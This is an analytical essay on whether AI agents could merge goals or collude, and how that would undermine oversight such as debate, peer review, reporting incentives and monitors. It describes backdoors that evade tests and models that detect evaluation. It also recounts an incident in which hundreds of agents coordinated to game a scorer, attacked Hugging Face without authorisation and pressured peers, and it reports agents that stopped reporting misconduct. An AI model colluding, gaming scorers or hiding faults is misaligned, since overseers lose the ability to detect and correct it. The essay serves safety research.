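An agent could deviate in this way if it had a backdoor that no test can find, or if it could tell a test from the real game. Being able to tell the two apart also defeats programs that simulate their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the worry that AI models behave differently when they can tell that people are evaluating them.

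The theorem doesn't rule out every merger, because agents can change the ordinary game. Dai's conditional successor changes it by removing the loss an agent would otherwise risk by handing over first. But each party still has to verify the successor, and a backdoor in it would bring the loss back.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation needs. They used the same eight programs as in their simulations with full transparency, again with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program cooperated if it gave a high enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They called the required probability "caution". Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). Some signals reflected how similarly programs behaved, and others how similar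 their code was. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges, where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

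The paperclip maker, which needs to be 84 per cent sure of its partner, would fall between the rows for 0.8 and 0.9. But the table doesn't give a precise requirement for real AIs, because these agents knew their opponent was one of eight programs, while a real AI could be running almost anything. Even the existence of a single threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency.

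### Who gains from better inspection

Better interpretability could let people read a neural network's goals, and AIs could use the same methods on each other. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help agents reason about one another's behaviour. In their experiments, cooperation generally increased with transparency. Between AIs that oversee each other, such cooperation is collusion.

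Existing tools show how this could happen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 language models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its partner has planted a backdoor in the successor. If a scanner this accurate finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 per cent, which is below the 16 per cent that the paperclip maker can accept, so a tool made to protect people would have made the merger worthwhile. But the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that somebody has trained a model to conceal, so an AI facing a capable opponent should trust it much less.

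People get the same view of a model, and they can often act on it sooner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds clues to a model's hidden behaviour without triggering it. One test model would repeat a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a marker for deployment. The method found phrases similar to the marker, such as "you are now deployed", although none of them triggered the behaviour. A clue like this could be enough for a developer to delay a release and investigate. An AI deciding whether to give up everything it has would need far more evidence, and would also have to rule out hidden copies and withheld resources, which no study of a network's weights would reveal.

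Developers also have their own models' weights and training records, while a rival company's AI may only be able to send those models questions. Developers can therefore use interpretability tools without giving AIs the same access to one another. They lose some of this advantage when they ask one AI to examine another's internals.

AIs could use secret keys to hide information from people. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their backdoor can also serve as proof of who trained a model. Anyone who has the key can check it by running the model on two inputs, and nobody else can efficiently produce a valid key. An AI that trained other models could mark them in a way that human inspectors would not find, then share the key only with a chosen partner. The mark would identify the trainer but prove nothing about the model's goal, so it would help AIs recognise each other more than it would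 help them merge.

Better interpretability probably helps human overseers more than it helps AIs merge, as long as people control the weights and are willing to act on what they find. One clear sign of a dangerous goal gives overseers reason to stop a deployment, while AIs considering a merger need strong evidence about everything that could go wrong. Overseers would lose this advantage if AIs came to understand one another's networks much better than people could.

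## Do agents need a merger in order to act as one?

Companies already run many copies of the same model at once, and the copies might act together without changing their goals or building a successor. The online essay *AGIs as collectives* argues that a developer who trained a single artificial general intelligence would want to copy it many times to get more work out of it. If the copies cooperated, it might make sense to treat the group as one AI. The essay compares this to how humans might look to chimpanzees, since no single human was clever enough to take over the world and it took millions of humans learning from one another to do it.

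Such a group could still be less single-minded than one AI of equal ability, because its members might have different goals. A commenter on the essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, but suggested some ways to tell them apart. One was to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If each side still pursues a goal, there were two AIs. This test can also distinguish a merger from an alliance if we ask which goal each side pursues after the cut, because each half of a joint successor would keep the combined goal.

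### The claim that two AIs are already one

A participant in another online discussion made the much stronger claim that two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. The participant argued that if two AIs together would choose a strategy, some possible single AI would choose it too, so two superintelligent AIs already form one superintelligent mind whose utility function combines theirs.

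The first step is true but proves very little. One can describe a single agent that does whatever two agents do, even if they are at war. A general who commanded both armies and ordered them to attack each other would produce the same battle. What matters is whether this imagined agent's utility function really is a combination of the two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A's payoff has weight w, between 0 and 1, and B's has weight 1 − w. Mutual defection then scores

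w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1

and mutual cooperation scores 3. No choice of weights makes mutual defection the better option, so two agents that both defect are not acting like one agent with a combined goal. Neither are the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker if they go to war. War is worth 84 and 56 to them, and a joint successor could make 100 of each, so no weighting favours war.

Talking doesn't change this, because a promise leaves the payoffs as they were. The two agents act like one only if they have settled on a Pareto-optimal plan and each has good reason to carry it out. So the claim is true only after bargaining and enforcement have succeeded, the two things that make a merger difficult. At that point, a formal merger may add little until enforcement fails or something happens that the plan didn't cover.

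### Cooperation between similar agents

Exact copies may be able to cooperate without any enforcement. If an agent in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma knows that its opponent is an exact copy with the same information, it knows the copy will make the same choice. They will get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so cooperating looks better. If the opponent is only similar, cooperating looks at least as good as defecting when the chance that both make the same choice is 5/7 or more. The threshold is the same when the opponent predicts the agent's move from the agent's code.

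Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect even against an exact copy.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid this dispute by asking what the agents' owners should do. Each owner chooses a policy for its agent. Before acting, each agent sees a single number that says how different the two policies are, and never sees the other's code. In the simplest example, an agent cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold that its owner has set, and otherwise defects. The number is

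|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two thresholds and Z is a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the first agent cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. To see when this is an equilibrium, let mutual cooperation pay G to each and mutual defection 1, and let a player who defects against a cooperator get G + 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold by a small amount x. Its agent now defects with probability 2x, because its threshold is lower and the measured difference is higher. The other agent notices only the difference, and defects with probability x. Each defection gains the first owner 1, and each defection by the other agent costs it G, so its payoff is

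G + 2x − Gx

Lowering the threshold therefore brings no gain if G is at least 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since two owners who set thresholds of zero or below have no reason to change them.

A stronger temptation to defect makes full cooperation harder to sustain. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1. An agent that lowers its threshold by x then gains about 4x and loses about 3x, which is a net gain. With the same error and the same kind of policy, each agent cooperates two thirds of the time in the most cooperative equilibrium.

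Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove that a suitable measure of difference can support essentially the same range of outcomes as reading each other's code. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, but those ones depend on contrived measures. If the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies and meets one further technical condition, the best equilibrium in a certain class of symmetric games gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

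Similarity could therefore let some agents cooperate without negotiating terms, but it would help less when the agents are unequal in strength. A weak AI can copy a strong one's policy without getting its factories or weapons. The agents also need a reliable way to measure how much their policies differ. A mediator might provide this, or the agents might see that both policies came from the same code, but an agent that could fake similarity could exploit its partner.

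The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a network can cooperate to any degree. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. In one set of runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The two networks then took turns learning the best response to each other. They ended up partly cooperating in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Without the preliminary training, none of 26 runs led to cooperation. So similar agents can keep cooperating while each pursues its own payoff, but in this experiment they had to start with a tendency to cooperate with their copies, and they lost part of it as they trained against each other.

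Language models also respond to information about how similar they are to the other player. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a similarity score and found that they differed drastically in how they used it. Some newer models behaved consistently across games, payoffs and wordings. The data used to compute the score made little or no difference to how much the models cooperated, even though two models could agree on most questions and still act differently in a dilemma. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. An agent that did this might cooperate with a stranger as if it were a copy, and would get nothing if the stranger always defected.

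### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating with each other, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident using OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

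The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face's systems.

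The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They used AI to label the motives in each agent's written reasoning, and an agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
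| **Helping other agents or returning a favour** | 21 |

The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. It had taken over notes from an earlier agent with the same task.

Some agents risked their own results for the group. Several of the group's projects needed volunteers for experiments that could make a volunteer fail its task or end its run. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and sometimes pressured them. One agent that had promised to take part tried to postpone by two hours, but apparently agreed after another told it that the result would help hundreds of others and asked it to keep its word. A different agent still had a very large budget, but after others urged it to go ahead, it decided that its own prospects were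 probably close to nothing and that the sacrifice was rational. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal account, calls this behaviour "peer altruism" and reports that several volunteers ended their runs early.

But the agents didn't act like a single mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause or refused to join the attack. One agent proposed a type of risky experiment, then cancelled its own minutes before it would have finished because it thought the risk to its task was too great. After some confusion over identities, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so others could tell who sent them.

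Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no agents that took help while avoiding work for the group. They also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted a human.

These findings are limited because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. They also didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully. The agents' reasons are therefore much less well established than the number of agents involved.

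### Why the agents worked together

Self-interest explains much of the cooperation. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and one agent's success would not have made another's less likely. But self-interest does not explain why agents took risks that could benefit only others.

How much those risks reveal depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task, and that by sacrificing itself it would raise the chances of each of 300 others by one percentage point. If it values another agent's success at a fraction k of its own, it should volunteer when

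300 × 0.01 × k > p, or k > p/3

For volunteering to make sense, an agent that gives itself a 60 per cent chance of success has to value another's success at more than a fifth of its own, but at a 1 per cent chance the threshold falls to one three-hundredth. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so even a slight concern for others could explain why they volunteered.

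The agents may have learned a shared goal in training, but running the same model does not by itself give them one. Each agent had its own task and its own score, like two copies of a paperclip maker that each value only the paperclips they make. They would share a goal only if training had taught the model to value the group's success. Training that rewards agents for a team's results could do this, since an agent would sometimes earn more by giving up its own part of the task. But this is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI has withdrawn the main model even from its own researchers.

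OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to habits of teamwork carried over from training. It trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official communication tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that, in rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised other ways to collaborate, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with many agents joining in as soon as they found the others. It also suggests that an agent might treat another's message as part of its own work, without checking whose goal the message served.

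Persuasion clearly affected some agents. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. It describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A quarter of the agents in the table above mentioned an assignment. Persuasion can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first agents had to start communicating before anyone could persuade them.

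The agents may also have reasoned that copies make similar choices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances of a model, and quotes an agent that cited "peers doing it" to justify continuing. But that agent was following the others, not treating its own choice as evidence of what they would choose. Hundreds of similar agents may also react the same way to the same message without considering their similarity.

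The agents' similarity probably made it easier for them to work together, whatever their motives. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were running the same or similar models on similar tasks. Hanson had argued that agents with identical values could still coordinate badly, but his argument was about values rather than shared conventions, and these agents may have started with many of the conventions they needed.

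The published evidence supports learned teamwork and persuasion more strongly than a shared goal or reasoning about copies as explanations for agents acting together. Agents that had learned habits of teamwork would readily join a group, and other agents would direct their work through messages. The prospect of a general solution would give most of them their own reason to stay.

### What the incident says about mergers

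The incident shows that hundreds of near-copies can act together, and do serious harm, without a merger. It also fits Drexler's view that similar agents collude more easily. But it is weak evidence that agents with different goals could reach a bargain. Nearly all the agents ran one model, the others came from the same company, and they all wanted the same kind of help. They didn't have to divide a fixed resource or agree on the weights in a joint utility function. An agent could share a discovery and still use it, whereas the paperclip maker would have to give up factories it could otherwise keep.

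A better test would repeat the setting in a sealed simulation, with no real companies to attack, and vary the models and their goals separately. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix models from different developers. In half the groups of each kind, every agent could pass. In the other half, only a fixed number could, so an agent that helped another would reduce its own chances. The tasks should be difficult but possible, so that an agent that gave up its run would lose a chance to pass.

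If mixed groups cooperated as often as groups of copies when everyone could pass, shared origins would not be necessary for cooperation. If copies cooperated while competing for limited places, that would suggest that similarity can outweigh a conflict of interest. The closest case to a merger is a mixed group whose members compete. If those agents negotiated terms, kept to them when cheating would have benefited them, and gave up something valuable before receiving anything in return, that would support Dai's view that AIs with different goals can combine. It would still be evidence about deals rather than mergers, since none of the agents would have changed its goal.

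Further changes could help to distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce cooperation if it is correct |
|---|---|
| **Shared goal from training** | Use models whose training never rewarded a group's success |
| **Persuasion** | Let agents share findings but block requests and orders |
| **Imitation of teamwork** | Use models that have had no training in working with other agents |
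| **Reasoning that copies choose alike** | Tell copies that the other agents are unrelated models |

Agents built on different developers' models might still be similar, or believe they were. Wang and colleagues found strong correlations between the preferences of models from different companies, and models tend to overestimate how similar others are to themselves. The researchers would therefore have to measure how similarly the agents behaved when alone and how similar they believed they were.

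A public project that runs models from several companies together gives a rough idea of how mixed groups might behave. Its observers have often seen agents drift from their assigned goals, but have not seen them start working for the good of the group, as OpenAI's agents did. The observers have not searched all their records for such behavior, and their agents' tasks are very different from OpenAI's hacking tests, so the contrast doesn't show that mixing models prevents it.

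## What checks between AIs lose when their goals combine

When people use one AI to check another, they rely on the two having different goals, and a merger removes that difference. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when AI agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to. The paper calls this last failure collusion even if the agents never had a reason to compete, so the term covers merged agents too.

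Hammond and colleagues point out that many of the more promising proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on the agents having different objectives, and that collusion would immediately undermine these proposals. When they wrote, very few researchers had tested how well the proposals would hold up.

### Reporting a colleague

Suppose two agents have both broken a rule, and each can report the other or stay silent. Their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with silence as cooperation and reporting as defection:

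| | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay silent** | 3, 3 | 6 |
| **One reports** | 5, 0 | 5 |
| **Both report** | 1, 1 | 2 |

Separate agents report each other, because each scores higher by reporting, whatever the other does. The overseers therefore learn about both offences, unless the agents have some way to rely on each other. A merged pair that gives both agents' goals equal weight cares only about the total score, so it stays silent and gets a total of 6.

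The overseers could offer a bigger reward for reporting. The reported agent gets nothing, so the reporter's payoff would have to exceed the 6 that the pair gets from an undiscovered offence. But a reward that large may give the pair a reason to stage offences. Suppose honest work would earn them 4 in total, which is why they broke the rule to get 6. If a report brings 7, they do best to have one agent break the rule and the other report it, as often as they can.

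A heavier fine doesn't solve this, because the pair considers only the sum of the reward and the fine. It reports a real offence only if the total after a report is above 6, but it has a reason to stage an offence unless that total is below 4, so no total makes it report real offences without also giving it a reason to stage them. The same conflict arises whenever a hidden offence is worth more than honest work, which is when overseers most need reports.

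Human inspections can break the deadlock. If inspectors discover a hidden offence with probability p and leave the pair with nothing, silence has an expected value of 6 × (1 − p), which is less than the 4 from honest work when p is above one third. But the pair then does better by working honestly, so the inspections deter the offence without the reward.

Today's agents report or stay silent mostly out of habits they learned in training. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave coding tasks to 420 teams of three agents, each team running a single model. One test in each task contradicted the instructions, so code that followed the instructions could not pass. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had cheated to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 agents mentioned the cheating in 90 per cent of their final reports, or 96.7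 per cent when told that a human auditor read the team's chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents mentioned it in 86.7 per cent, whether or not they were told about the auditor. None of the other five models exceeded 20 per cent, although one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the announcement and so had nothing to report. Across all models, mentioning the auditor raised reporting only from 29 to 31 per cent.

AI agents can also make one another more likely to cheat. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78.3 per cent cheated when a scripted teammate said nothing, 98.3 per cent when it admitted cheating, and 45 per cent when it said it had reported the faulty test honestly.

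A habit of reporting doesn't depend on the payoffs in the table, so it might survive even if agents came to share a goal. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. Every copy received the same reward for the group's result. They then tested versions of the model from different stages of training in three invented scenarios.

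The agents kept refusing to do harm. None joined a cyberattack or took control from humans, and at every stage at least 99 per cent of those playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training went on, they told humans about the problems much less often. In the cyberattack scenario, which recreates the July 2026 incident, at least one agent alerted the evaluations team in 77 per cent of runs at training step 50, 20 per cent at step 100, and at most 3 per cent from step 150 onwards. Until step 180, agents in nearly every run still considered raising the alarm. Reporting also fell almost to zero in the takeover scenario. In the safety report scenario, the share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68 per cent to below 40, returned to 68, and ended at 53.

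Sharing a training reward differs from merging goals, and Zarov and colleagues did not run a comparison in which each agent trained alone. They suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments can't confirm this. The results do show that overseers who measure only whether agents refuse to take part could miss a collapse in reporting.

### Debate before a human judge

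Debate relies on each AI having a reason to expose the other's errors, since the judge can pick only one winner. If winning is worth 1 and losing −1, the payoffs always add up to zero, so the debaters can't both gain from a merger. If they merged anyway with equal weights, their joint goal would be met equally well whichever one won.

When two debaters merge their goals, one's win cancels the other's loss, so any interest they share outside the debate decides what they do. Suppose one debater defends a false answer and its opponent has spotted the flaw. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and both debaters also gain s if the judge accepts the false answer, perhaps because it would lead people to give AIs more freedom. An opponent with separate goals gets 1 by exposing the flaw and −1 + s by keeping quiet, so it exposes the flaw as long as s is less than 2, the difference between winning and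 losing. A merged pair gets a total of 0 if the flaw comes out and 2s if it doesn't, so it hides the flaw for any s above zero.

Researchers who study debate usually write rules that set the debaters against each other, then work out what good players would do. According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), the 2018 paper that proposed debate mentions only briefly that one side's gain is the other's loss, and does not analyse the resulting game. In Sornwanee's model, each debater wants the judge to pick its answer but also slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. There are two possible answers, and the true one is slightly easier to argue for. The debaters announce their answers in turn, and they argue only if they disagree.

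With two debaters, both give the true answer, because the evidence settles a tie in favour of the truth. With three, a tie is impossible. The debater with the deciding vote would choose the false answer, and the others want to be on the winning side, so all three give it. (If the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right but the truth is harder to argue for, the results are reversed.) Adding a third debater can therefore make debate fail even when the debaters have separate goals. Debate between two also fails if they merge their goals. The judge always picks exactly one of them, so their combined payoff from winning is 1 whatever they say. Their small shared preference for a mistaken judge then determines their answer, and they agree on the false one without a debate.

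Stronger guarantees for individual debaters don't remove this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees based on dominant strategies, which are best for a player whatever the other does. These guarantees ensure that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, but they don't cover a pair that changes both strategies together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defection is a dominant strategy, yet a pair that merges its goals with equal weights cooperates.

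*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. In this plan, the same system plays both sides during training, so the two players are rewarded for opposing outcomes but may still want the same things. The paper discusses the danger that the debaters avoid certain good counterarguments because they don't want humans to know about them, which is what a merged pair would do. The developer would therefore need evidence that the debaters are playing as well as they can. One suggestion is to train one debater further while leaving the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater's reward doesn't fall much, it was probably not holding back.

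Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get robust evidence of this kind, and say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They want a separate argument that the research agent will not covertly coordinate with a second copy that advises the developers. So they treat the separateness of the two copies as something a developer must prove.

AI debaters can lead a judge to a correct verdict while also pursuing another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims, so it can choose the set that also serves a hidden objective, such as influencing what the judge believes about some other question. In their model, the hidden information that reaches the judge in each round may be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They reduce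 this by having the opposing debater look for slight biases that persist from round to round. This remedy depends on the opponent having a reason to look, which it would lack if it shared the hidden objective.

Rewards can also make agents compete without a debate. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers two agents that should each choose an action matching some true value. Suppose one agent prefers to be 3 units too high and the other 1 unit too low. The designer doesn't know these biases, but does know how one agent's bias depends on the other's. In the paper, the designer sets rewards that depend on the gap between the two actions. In equilibrium, the gap reveals both biases and the rewards correct for them, so the designer can make the errors as small as they like.

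If the agents instead maximise their total payoff, the corrections in their two rewards cancel out, leaving only a penalty for disagreeing. Both actions then settle close to the true value plus the average of the two biases, so they are about 1 unit too high. A merged pair's actions would be close to the true value only if the original biases were equal and opposite.

### Panels of independent reviewers

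Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Reviewers with one goal give no such protection against faults they prefer to hide, because all three keep quiet about the same ones. If 5 per cent of faults are of this kind and the reviewers look honestly for the rest, the panel misses about 5.1 per cent of all faults. That still looks better than the 10 per cent that a single honest reviewer misses, but the panel catches none of the faults that matter to its goal.

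Real panels of AI models fall well short of independence even without a merger. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth roughly this many independent ones:

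k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets of questions that Kohli used. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time.

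More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If that multiple applied to the three reviewers above, they would jointly miss about 0.8 per cent of faults instead of 0.1. Adding judges of a different type helped. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and including five smaller models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.8.

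A shared goal among AI reviewers is a more serious problem than shared mistakes. Overseers can measure how often reviewers make the same mistakes and allow for it. But if the reviewers had merged their goals, their errors might look independent on ordinary questions, because they would fail together only when it served their shared goal.

Overseers who don't know the right answers sometimes score reviewers against one another instead. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents each receive a clue about whether conditions are right for some action. Conditions are right half the time, and both clues are then strong. Otherwise one clue is strong and the other weak. People want the agents to act only when conditions are right, whereas the agents always prefer to act. The rewards cancel this preference and pay each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's report:

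| Reported clues | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Both strong** | 7/9, 7/9 | 14/9 |
| **One strong, one weak** | 1/9, 1 | 10/9 |
| **Both weak** | −1, −1 | −2 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with either clue expects to score 2/9 more by telling the truth than by lying. Both agents therefore report honestly and act only when they should. A merged pair cares about its combined score, so it always reports two strong clues. It then always acts, and is right only half the time. The scheme works only if each agent cares about its own score, because the overseers can check the reports only against each other.

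### Checks that do not need separate goals

Four kinds of oversight remain available after a merger because they don't depend on one AI exposing another: inspection by people, study of a model's internals, limits on access and resources, and tests with known answers. Each has weaknesses that a merger may make worse.

Human inspectors can't become part of the merged agent, although an AI may deceive them. Some evidence suggests that they add something AI judges lack. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' answers before and after they read a debate, and found that only the humans' answers improved. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents describing how to manipulate AI judges, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the score in 4 per cent of cases when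 it expected another model to grade the reviews, and never when it expected a human. Because the documents were about AI judges, this doesn't show that models generally leave human judges alone. People are also slow, and developers turned to AI reviewers because much of the work is too long or difficult for people to check. After a merger, inspectors would have to find faults without another AI to point them out honestly.

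Interpretability tools could show that two models pursue the same goal even if neither reports the other. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that overseers will need new methods of looking inside models to tell whether debaters are holding back. But some interpretability methods use one AI to explain another, and Hammond and colleagues list these among the proposals that collusion threatens. Overseers would therefore need to do at least part of this work without help from AIs that might have merged.

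Limits on access work whatever an AI's goals are. In the plan described by Buhl and colleagues, the research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The copy that advises the developers can't run code. These restrictions limit how much harm a dishonest agent can do before people look at its work, but the paper could still mislead its readers.

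Limits must also apply to the group. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models working together produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3 per cent. A developer who judged each model's permissions separately would have underestimated what the pair could do. Drexler's restrictions on communication may stop agents from agreeing to merge, but they do less once agents already share a goal, because each can work out much of what the others would want.

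Permissions also should not depend too much on how an AI performs in tests. Bergemann and colleagues study a case in which a capable model can pretend to be less capable but not the reverse. If more capable models are also more biased, the designer gains nothing by asking models to reveal their ability and does best by offering them all the same set of permitted actions.

Overseers can test AI reviewers by planting faults in the work and counting how many they report. Suppose a panel of three reviewers misses two of 100 planted faults. If the reviewers are honest, their errors are independent, and all three miss the same fault 0.1 per cent of the time, a result at least this bad would occur only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so it would be strong evidence that something was wrong. If their errors are correlated and all three miss the same fault 0.8 per cent of the time, it would occur about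 18 per cent of the time and be much weaker evidence. Overseers therefore need to know how often honest reviewers fail together before they can recognise dishonest ones. The small sets of trusted examples that Hossain and colleagues recommend would help to measure this.

These tests work only if the planted faults include the kinds that a merged panel would hide, and if the reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones. Nobody can plant a type of fault that no one has thought of, so a panel could pass every test and still hide faults of a new type.

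### Could a merged goal be easier to oversee?

A merger might benefit people if one of the agents serves human interests, because the joint goal would include those interests and an AI that once ignored people would have to give them some weight. Overseers would also have one goal to study instead of two. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable agents that faithfully serve their own users can together produce disasters. Two such agents might avoid a conflict by merging.

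The benefit depends on the weights. Suppose the joint goal gives human interests a weight of w and the other AI's goal 1 − w. Hiding a certain fault would cost people c and gain the other goal g. The merged agent reveals the fault only if

w × c > (1 − w) × g

A separate reviewer that served people would reveal a fault whenever c, the harm to people, was above zero. With equal weights, the merged agent would hide a fault that harmed people by 2 and advanced the other goal by 5. It would refuse an action that harmed people by 20 for the same gain, which the other AI would have taken on its own. The merger therefore prevents some of the worst actions, but people lose a reviewer that would have told them about the rest. If human interests had a weight of 0.9, the agent would hide a fault only when the gain to the other goal was more than nine times the harm to people. But a powerful AI would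 have no reason to accept a weight of only 0.1 for its own goal.

Overseers would also need to know how much weight the joint goal gives each AI's original goal. If they could read a joint goal that precisely, they could probably have read the untrusted AI's goal before the merger and declined to run it. Otherwise, they would have replaced a trusted reviewer with an agent whose goals they could only guess. A merger makes most sense when people can't stop the untrusted AI anyway, so a share of its goal is the best they can get.

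Experiments show that cooperation between AIs can help people or weaker models find the truth. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models worked together to identify exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence, instead of each trying to win. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for standard debate. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trained one agent to converse and another to give it feedback, and rewarded both for answers that were safe without refusing harmless requests.

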